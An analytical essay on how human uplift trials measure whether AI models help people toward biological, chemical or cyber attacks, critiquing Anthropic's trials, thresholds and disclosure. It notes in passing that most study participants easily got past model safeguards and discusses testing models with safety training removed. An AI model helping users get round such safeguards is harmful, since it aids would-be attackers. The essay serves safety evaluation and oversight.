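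They also report that 90% of participants with AI had little difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the figure counts people who gave no indication of difficulty in what they wrote. Some may have had trouble without mentioning it, and others may never have asked anything that a model would refuse.

This study has weaknesses that Active Site's trial avoided. Ten people did most of the short questions, which is a small sample regardless of how many answers they gave. The researchers also alternated the conditions instead of assigning them at random, and some participants were new to biology but had experience testing language models. These weaknesses seem unlikely to explain a more than threefold improvement.

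Both studies used models from mid-2025, so the much larger uplift in one of them can't be due to newer AI. The participants differed, but the tasks differed more. Zhang and colleagues asked for answers, which a model can supply directly. In the laboratory study, participants had to work out what to ask, carry out the model's advice by hand, and notice days later that something had gone wrong. A beginner using AI might therefore be able to give expert-level written answers long before he can do an expert's job.

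### What AI companies have tested

AI companies run smaller trials before they release a model, mostly using written tasks. In an early example, published in January 2024, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Participants with GPT-4 wrote somewhat better answers about creating a biological threat than those with only the internet. On a ten-point scale, their accuracy scores were higher by 0.88 points among biologists and 0.25 among students, and their completeness scores by 0.82 and 0.41. OpenAI did not find these differences statistically significant, but with about 25 people in each condition at each level of expertise, only a large effect would have reached significance. GPT-4 is now outdated, but the apparent larger gain for experts is still relevant.

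In 2025, Anthropic tested whether its models would help beginners write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues report that people with Claude Opus 4 did notably better, and that this contributed to Anthropic's decision to release the model under stricter protections. They describe company trials of this period as extremely small, with perhaps eight to ten participants.

Later trials used more qualified people. The first four rows below come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released when it published the card in April 2026. The last three come from its card for the later Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In each case, the versions Anthropic tested on attack-related tasks had their safety training removed.

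| Trial | People with AI | Comparison | Time | Result | Missing from the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology protocol, Opus 4.5 | 10 | 11 with internet only | 16 hours over 4 days | 5.6 critical failures | Control arm's failures, who graded |
| Virology protocol, Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6 with internet only | 16 hours over 3 days | 6.6 critical failures | The same |
| Virology protocol, Mythos Preview | 12 | The same 6 | 16 hours over 3 days | 4.3 critical failures | The same |
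| Catastrophe plan, Mythos Preview | 10 | None described | Up to 16 hours | No plan both much improved by AI and likely to work | Scores |
| Chemistry plan, Mythos 5 | 7 | 3 with internet only | Not stated | "Significant uplift" | Scores, time |
| Catastrophe plan, Mythos 5 | 5 teams of 3 | None described | Not stated | Critical gaps in every plan | Scores, time |
| Crop protection, Mythos 5 | 6 pairs | No arm without AI | 16 hours | Generalists matched specialists | Scores |

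External or independent experts graded the last four. Anthropic doesn't say in these accounts whether it assigned people to the conditions at random.

### Counting fatal mistakes

The virology trials are the most informative of these because they have a control arm and a detailed rubric. Biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in weapons or defence, wrote a complete procedure for recovering a virus. Graders scored each procedure out of 96 points and checked it for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail.

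Anthropic's (2026) card for Mythos Preview reports that people with that model averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people with Opus 4.6, and that their protocols were significantly better than those of the control arm. The company's benchmark for a notable result was an average below 1.8. Even the best protocol had two critical failures, so everyone would have failed under simple pass-or-fail grading, and the trial would have shown no uplift. Counting critical failures allowed the trial to detect differences that this grading would have missed.

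The groups are too small for fine comparisons between models. People with the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, one fewer than people with Opus 4.6. The extra day may have helped them, or the two groups of ten may have differed in ability. Because a one-point difference can favor the older model, the 2.3-point improvement with Mythos Preview also deserves some caution.

It is also unclear how much a fall from 6.6 to 4.3 fatal mistakes changes the real risk. A procedure with four fatal mistakes still fails. It is closer to working than one with seven only if its author can find and fix the remaining four, which the trial did not test. Anthropic also notes that someone with a perfect protocol would still have much to do, because the laboratory work is difficult even for experts.

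Mythos Preview also attempted the task five times on its own, with extra tools, and averaged 4.0 critical failures, compared with 4.3 for the biologists who used it. As in the study by Zhang and colleagues, it isn't clear that the people added anything to the model's answer, even though the biologists had doctorates in the subject.

### Trials without a control arm

All ten participants in the catastrophe-planning exercise had Mythos Preview. Graders judged their plans to be about as good as those from earlier generations of models. The exercise can show that the plans had serious gaps, but it can't measure uplift as this field usually defines it, because no group worked without AI. Anthropic says that it measures uplift relative to the tools of 2023, but none of the participants worked with those tools.

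The version with Mythos 5 had five teams, each with a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of language models. Such teams are a more realistic model of a capable group than a lone biologist with a chatbot. Anthropic describes the uplift as moderate to high, but this is based on the teams' own reports, and METR's trial with developers showed how wrong such reports can be. The graders' finding that every plan had critical gaps is more useful.

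The chemistry trial had a control arm of three people. Anthropic calls the participants non-experts, presumably because they had not worked on weapons, though all ten had PhDs in chemistry. Even three controls can provide useful evidence. There are 120 ways to choose three people out of ten, so chance alone would give the controls the three lowest scores less than 1% of the time. Without the scores, readers can't tell whether that happened, or whether "significant" refers to a statistical test.

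Anthropic considered a result from the crop-protection exercise its strongest single piece of evidence that Mythos 5 can substitute for rare expertise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three pairs without a specialist did better than every pair with one on both scientific quality and feasibility.

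If all six pairs had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five. The result therefore fits Anthropic's conclusion that the model removed the specialists' advantage, but it also fits a smaller advantage that couldn't be detected with only six pairs. Because every pair had the model, the exercise doesn't show how large the advantage would have been without it.

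Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, or 72.5 on average. Two people working 16 hours each put in a total of four working days, so they would have been about 18 times as fast if the estimate refers to one person's days. Nobody did the work without AI, so the figure is a guess, though the graders weren't judging their own productivity. A single control pair working for a few weeks would have provided a rough check.

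### Computer attacks

Companies' published evidence on computer security relies heavily on models working alone. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes them as its strongest models yet for cybersecurity tasks, based on a series of benchmarks.

Such scores may be a better measure of danger in computer security than in biology, because an AI agent can carry out a computer attack on its own. But only a trial with people can show how much further a beginner would get with the agent than with ordinary hacking tools, or whether a skilled attacker would gain more than a beginner.

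## Which lessons carry over to dangerous-capability trials

Designers of dangerous-capability uplift trials have to worry most about flaws that make uplift look too small. If a trial misses a real effect, a safety assessor who trusts it may let a company release a model that helps somebody make a weapon. The harm is smaller when a law firm trusts a trial that exaggerates uplift, because the firm only wastes money on software.

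Suppose *p* is the probability that a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards. An assessor who wants the lowest expected cost should require them whenever:

*p > cost of needless safeguards / (cost of needless safeguards + cost of missing the danger)*

If missing a real danger is as bad as adding an unnecessary safeguard, the safeguard is justified when the probability of danger is above 50%. If missing the danger is 99 times as bad, the cut-off falls to 1%. Evidence too weak to justify buying a tool can therefore still justify a safeguard.

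Anthropic made a choice of this kind with Claude Fable 5. At launch, it sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that this inconvenienced many harmless users, but misuse could have been catastrophic and holding the model back would have delayed it by weeks or months. In August 2026, Anthropic cut these diversions by about 85%. Researchers in virology, toxicology and molecular design still got the less capable model, which does real harm if their work would have led to treatments.

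### Which way each bias points

| Flaw in the trial | Usual effect on measured uplift | Claim it flatters |
|---|---|---|
| Control participants secretly use AI | Too low | Safety |
| Participants get less from the model than it can give | Too low | Safety |
| The model refuses or holds back | Too low | Safety |
| Participants have little reason to persist | Usually too low | Safety |
| The time limit stops both arms from finishing | Too low | Safety |
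| Only people with AI can finish in time | Too high | The seller's |
| Graders know who had AI | Towards what they expect or want | Either |
| Most people can do the tasks unaided | Too low | Safety |
| The tasks are neater than real work | Usually too high | The seller's |

A time limit can make the measured benefit of AI larger or smaller. In Active Site's laboratory trial, people with AI tended to succeed sooner at keeping cells alive than people without it. A five-week trial might have shown a larger gap on that task than the full eight weeks did. On the harder tasks, it would have ended when almost no one had succeeded.

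Several small flaws can together hide a large effect. Suppose that AI raises the true success rate from 5% to 15%. If a fifth of the control arm secretly uses it, that arm's rate rises to 7%. If a third of the treatment arm gets nothing from the model, because of refusals or poor prompting, that arm's rate falls to about 11.7%. The ratio between the two arms' success rates is then about 1.7 instead of 3.

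A company testing its own model to help sell it will train the users well and choose the best settings. It gains much less from doing so in a dangerous-capability trial, which could delay the product. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, point out that AI companies have an incentive to test too little. Even without dishonesty, a mediocre effort to get help from the model is enough to produce a reassuring result.

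Refusals are the easiest of these problems to reduce, because a company can test a version of the model without its safety training. But that version can be less capable in other ways. Anthropic used such a version for much of its testing of Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026. It still occasionally refused, and Anthropic suspects that it was worse than the released model at judging which plans would work. Anthropic had relied partly on this poor judgment to conclude that Mythos 5.1 was below its highest danger threshold, and it says that the possible difference modestly reduces its confidence in that conclusion.

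Testing models without filters is still right, because filters can fail. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse in which about 50,000 contractors had access to unfiltered models. Anthropic reviewed the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but a safety case that depended on the filters would have been wrong throughout the lapse.

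### Methods that transfer with little change

Blind grading works the same way, although graders may be biased in the opposite direction. A company's own graders may hope that its new model is harmless. Outside graders should therefore score the plans, and researchers should mix in some made with an older model.

Registration should cover the alarm level as well as the analysis, because companies sometimes revise their criteria, and a criterion that can change between models is a poor safeguard against wishful interpretation. For example, Anthropic tests whether a model can design DNA that evades screening by companies that make DNA to order. In June 2026, Anthropic defined high concern as evading every screening method for at least one of ten pathogens. In September, it changed the definition to meeting all the test's criteria for all ten pathogens on every method, which is much harder.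 No model came near the new level, and Anthropic plans to retire the test because it doubts that the scores predict real success.

Measures of partial progress matter more in dangerous-capability trials than in trials of legal work. Nearly every law student finishes a memo, but almost no participants complete a dangerous task, so a trial that counts only completions leaves very little to compare.

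Researchers should also measure participants' skill with AI before assigning them to groups, and report uplift separately for the most skilled users. According to METR, 40% of the people with AI in Active Site's trial never uploaded a picture, although sending a photograph is an obvious way to get help with a failing experiment. Today's most skilled users may be a better guide than the average user to what ordinary users will be able to do in a year or two.

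An AI-alone arm costs little to run and, in safety trials, helps estimate what an attacker could achieve on paper. Anthropic reports that when Mythos Preview wrote virus-recovery protocols on its own, its five attempts scored between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the biologists who used the same model. A person who copied the model's answer would therefore have done at least as well as the typical biologist. An assessor should use the higher of the two results, the person with AI or the AI alone, as the estimate.

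### How an attacker differs from a lawyer

Trials of AI assistance to lawyers can recruit lawyers, but dangerous-capability trials can't recruit terrorists, so researchers use students or scientists instead. Paskov and colleagues note that these participants' motives and constraints differ from an attacker's. Participants who earn an hourly wage stop after eight weeks, while an attacker might keep trying for years. An attacker can also ask strangers for advice under a false pretext, which Active Site's participants could not do. A better design would allow both arms every realistic source of help and give only one arm the AI.

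A firm cares about the average lawyer because it pays all of them, but a single successful attacker could do enormous damage even if a thousand others fail. If a model enabled one person in a hundred to succeed at something nobody could do before, a treatment arm of 77 people would have a 46% chance of containing no such person. No successes among 77 people is compatible with a true success rate of up to nearly 4%.

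The rule for raising an alarm should account for a single highly successful participant, because an average can hide one. In the virus-protocol trial with Mythos Preview, Anthropic's threshold for concern was an average below 1.8 fatal mistakes. If one of the twelve biologists had written a flawless protocol and the other eleven had averaged 4.3 mistakes, the overall average would have been 3.9, far too high to raise an alarm. The company used a more suitable rule in its catastrophe-planning trial, where one sufficiently convincing plan would have raised the alarm.

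An attacker can also choose among pathways, while a trial usually tests only one. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that researchers have to restrict the possible pathways "in order to be able to study anything at all." Large uplift on one pathway is enough to show that a model can help, but if researchers find no uplift there, they learn little about the other pathways, especially if they picked that one because it was easy to study.

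The physical setting can bias the result either way. A trial that supplies a laboratory removes an obstacle that might have stopped an amateur. But as Ho and Berg acknowledge, many people already have access to suitable equipment, so they hardly face this obstacle.

### From an interval to a decision

Before a trial starts, the people who will act on the result should agree on the smallest uplift that would change their decision. For example, they might decide that a model needs stronger safeguards if it doubles an untrained person's chance of success. After the trial, they check whether the interval around the estimated uplift excludes a doubling.

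A seller who claims that a tool at least doubles output needs a confidence interval entirely above a twofold increase, while a company that claims its model doesn't double the danger needs one entirely below it. If the interval includes two, the trial supports neither claim. A law firm can then decline to buy the tool, but a safety assessor should assume that the model may double the danger.

The interval for the main result of Active Site's trial runs from 0.24 to 2.62. What it means for a decision depends on the ratio that matters:

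| Smallest ratio that would matter | Does the trial exclude it? |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | No |
| 2 | No |
| 3 | Yes, at the 95% level |
| 5 | Yes, at the 95% level |

The trial's designers had planned to detect a ratio of about 2.1. The interval includes that ratio, so the trial can't rule out the effect they were looking for. At 99% confidence, the upper limit would be about 3.8, which no longer excludes a tripling.

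The upper limit of 2.62 is also partly due to luck. If AI made no difference and 5% of people succeeded, the smallest ratio that a trial of this size would have an 80% chance of ruling out is about seven. This trial did better partly because the treatment arm happened to have one fewer success than the control arm. With two more successes in the treatment arm, the upper limit would have been above three.

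The team's pooled analysis gives a ratio of 1.42 for a typical further task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 14% chance that AI at least doubles success on such a task, and about a 1% chance that it triples it. An assessor with a 1% cut-off would therefore require safeguards if the danger is a doubling of success, but would face a close call if the danger is a tripling.

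All these numbers come from bright students using mid-2025 models in a laboratory that somebody else had equipped. Models were much stronger by December 2026, so 2.62 is not a reliable upper limit for a current one.

A trial needs many participants to reliably rule out a large increase in success. If 5% of people succeed unaided and AI has no effect, researchers need about 250 people per arm for an 80% chance of ruling out a tripling of that rate, and about 620 to rule out a doubling. If the default is to add safeguards until a trial rules out such an increase, companies have a reason to pay for better evidence. If the default is to release the model without safeguards, companies benefit from running trials too small to detect an effect.

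Anthropic followed the more cautious default in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections. It did so because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model could help people with basic scientific training build weapons, although it had not established that the model could.

### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a known kind of weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities, though it admits that this is hard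 to be sure of, and judges that the model does not reach CB-2.

A trial can inform a CB-1 decision much better than a CB-2 decision:

| | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses the model | People with basic training | A well-resourced team |
| What they try to make | Something known | Something new |
| Useful comparison | Similar people without the model | A team with a world-leading specialist |
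| Available participants | Thousands of students | Very few specialists |
| Grading | Harmless stand-ins and published methods | Mostly expert opinion |

The problem in the last row is the hardest to fix. When the task is to plan the recovery of a known virus, graders can compare the plan with a method that works. But nobody can safely build a new weapon to find out whether its design works. Anthropic says it could not test in practice the biological designs Mythos 5 produced before launch.

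A better CB-2 trial would give a harmless problem to three kinds of team: ordinary biologists alone, ordinary biologists with the model, and ordinary biologists with a leading specialist but no model. If they scored 40, 65 and 70 respectively, the model would have added 25 points, compared with 30 for the specialist.

Anthropic's crop-protection exercise comes closest to this, but every pair had access to the model. In June 2026, two of the three pairs without a plant-disease specialist beat every pair with one. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five pairs, the pairs with a specialist did slightly better, although graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of pair apart. The newer model seems unlikely to have been less able to replace a specialist. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card, assumes that it is at least as capable for dangerous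 purposes, despite some reviewers' lower ratings. With so few pairs, the change in ranking may just reflect who took part.

The definition of CB-2 has changed too. Until May 2026, it covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic (2026) says it revised the threshold to more closely match the danger it had in mind. A month earlier, it had argued that the old wording, read literally, would cover many models that merely make scientists more productive.

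The new wording usefully compares the model with a scarce specialist, but it also sets a threshold that is harder to reach. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team's work on new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success." That is significant help in the ordinary sense, but Anthropic still judged the model to be below CB-2. The company called this judgment much less clear than for earlier models, and restricted Fable 5's access to advanced biology anyway.

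*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes adding levels between the two thresholds, based on how far a model removes particular obstacles. These levels would suit uplift trials well because a trial can measure whether a model helps people find the right materials or correct a failed step, but no single trial can establish that the model replaces a world-leading expert.

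### Whether to test novices or experts

Supporters of expert trials argue that they give earlier warning than trials with beginners. Experts know what to ask and can tell when an answer is wrong, so they should benefit from a better model before beginners do. By the time beginners succeed, experts may have had dangerous help for years. Past attackers also often had scientific training. People with graduate degrees led the biological weapons programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and a senior American biodefence researcher probably carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001.

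Novices far outnumber experts. Suppose that one person in a million would commit mass murder if given the means. That would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, but 0.2 among 200,000 people with biology doctorates. An expert attacker would then need 1,500 times a novice's chance of success for the two groups to pose the same risk.

The first argument is about which trial will detect danger soonest, and the second is about where most of the danger will eventually come from. The numerical argument also depends on the one-in-a-million figure being the same for everybody, and it gives the same weight to a crude attack by a novice as to a sophisticated one by an expert.

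Some evidence suggests that experts get more from current models. In chemistry, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 gave more help to users with more expertise. With Mythos 5.1, experienced users more often caught the model's errors, while others carried them forward. But some experts who tested the earlier Mythos Preview thought it helped them most in the areas they knew least about. One warned that people may simply not notice errors outside their own field.

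The groups are also less distinct than the argument implies. Jia and colleagues estimate that a beginner can learn manual laboratory techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while the judgment needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years to develop. They cite an estimate that American institutions awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022. At that rate, forty years of graduates would total about five million people, including about five potential attackers under the one-in-a-million assumption.

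People with some training but no specialist knowledge therefore look like the best group to test first. There are enough of them to recruit, and they know enough to use a good answer. Trials with experts are still necessary for CB-2. Because experts differ so much, each could do one task with only the internet and a matched task with AI, with half of them doing the AI task first. This design needs fewer people, but doing the first task may affect how they perform on the second.

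### Trials that take longer than a release

Luca Righetti, who helped run Active Site's trial, drew several practical lessons from it in a note for METR. The first is that careful trials take too long for companies' release schedules. A company often has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running.

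Righetti suggests running large trials on a separate schedule, about every six months, and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model. During a dangerous period, a trial could run continuously and recruit new participants as new models appear. This works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after release. A company can't take back a model's weights once it has published them, so for open-weight models the evidence has to come before release.

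The trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti estimates that a leading virology benchmark cost $0.4 million and a broader biology one $2.9 million. Benchmarks can be rerun on new models, but models often beat them within months. Righetti considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, since the trial took four people more than a year of full-time work.

Giving participants another model to use is straightforward, as Righetti argues, because most of the cost is fixed. But if everyone in the treatment arm can choose among four models, the trial measures the effect of having all four. Estimating the newest model's effect separately takes another arm and more participants.

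Trials with experts will be harder still because experts are scarce, success in new research is difficult to define, and the work needs closer oversight. Righetti therefore wants researchers to start piloting such trials now. Righetti also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because the filters that block dangerous requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop.

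### The judgment on Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's decision in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2 shows how much can depend on a few people. Three chemistry experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4. Two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. The biology experts' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Anthropic also relied on the crop-protection exercise and on tests by its own science fellows.

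Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence agreed that the model was probably below CB-2, but they objected to how Anthropic reached that conclusion. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the evaluations that mattered most. The reviewers also found no sign that anyone outside the company had assessed the chemical and biological evidence as a whole, although outsiders had examined the model for other risks.

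The small number of experts is a serious weakness. If one chemist in five would have found the model as useful as a world-leading expert, a panel of three would include no such chemist about half the time. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had said it would treat top ratings from a third of its experts, and from at least three, as a meaningful sign of CB-2 capability. A panel of three chemists could meet that rule on its own only if all three gave the top rating.

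The reviewers also thought that one automated test might understate the model's ability. The model had two hours and about $50 of computation to design RNA sequences, while human experts were well paid for two to three hours of work. Anthropic's published results partly address this concern. In another version, the model had 24 hours, twice as much computation and the reports of earlier attempts, and it did better on every measure. However, there was no fair human comparison for that version, because the experts had not seen earlier attempts.

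Anthropic's card offers only a partial defence of the lack of an outside assessor. Independent experts graded the crop-protection exercise, but grading one exercise isn't the same as checking the conclusion. A stronger point in the company's favour is that it gave Mythos 5.1 the same expanded biology safeguards as Mythos 5, so an error about CB-2 would do less harm than if it had used the result to justify removing them.

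### What to keep secret

Researchers testing AI assistance to lawyers can publish their assignments and marking scheme, but those running a biological trial may have to withhold both, since a marking scheme that lists every step of a dangerous procedure is also a set of instructions. An attacker could even use the main result to choose a model.

Companies sometimes withhold more than security concerns explain. Ho and Berg discuss Anthropic's 2025 trial of bioweapon planning, in which people with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic set the level for significant additional risk at five times that score. If the maximum was 100%, nobody could reach the required 125%. There may be a sensible explanation, such as a scale that goes above 100%, but readers couldn't tell because Anthropic didn't state the range of possible scores. Stating it seems unlikely to help an attacker.

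Many other details are similarly harmless. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic disclosed that the same trial had groups of eight to ten people, lasted up to two days and used graders from the consultancy Deloitte. The institute credited none of the six other companies it examined with a human uplift trial.

A company can publish the number of people in each arm, how it assigned them, their scores and the range of the scale, the time limit, and how it trained the users. It can show the rubric, the transcripts and the name of the agent to vetted reviewers. Paskov and colleagues recommend this kind of tiered access, in which the amount of detail depends on the audience.

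### Four remedies

A standing panel would keep trained participants and graders ready for each new model. This would save the months that recruitment takes, and panel members would already know how to use AI well. But they would get better at the tasks with practice, which could look like progress by the models. Each round therefore needs new tasks and its own control arm, and trial organizers should gradually replace panel members.

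Repeated smaller trials would produce evidence sooner than one very large trial. Under the assumptions used above, four trials with 75 people per arm would together be large enough to exclude a tripling. However, the pooled result would average over several generations of models and could hide a sharp rise with the newest, so researchers should also plot the individual results in order.

Researchers can also give newer models the questions that participants asked in an earlier trial and grade the new answers. SecureBio and RAND's reanalysis of Active Site's transcripts suggests that this could be informative, because wrong advice explained many of the failures in the DNA task. The method takes days and requires no laboratory work. It can't show whether a beginner would follow the better advice, and a real conversation would change after the first different answer. It is best used to decide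 when a new trial is urgent, because an old null result is no longer reassuring if newer models correct most of the advice that had made success impossible.

Outside audits address the problems created by the company's motives and by secrecy, but not the problem of small samples. An auditor who sees the transcripts and scores can check whether the participants were trained well and whether the conclusion follows from the results. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, written with access to non-public material, concluded that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk in that area.

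Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has had the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. By mid-August it had not requested one, according to The Next Web.

Re-scoring old transcripts is cheap enough to do for every release, and a panel could follow within weeks. A full laboratory trial every six months would test whether those quicker methods predict what people can do. Auditors should see the evidence before release where possible, and be free to publish their conclusion even if the company disagrees.
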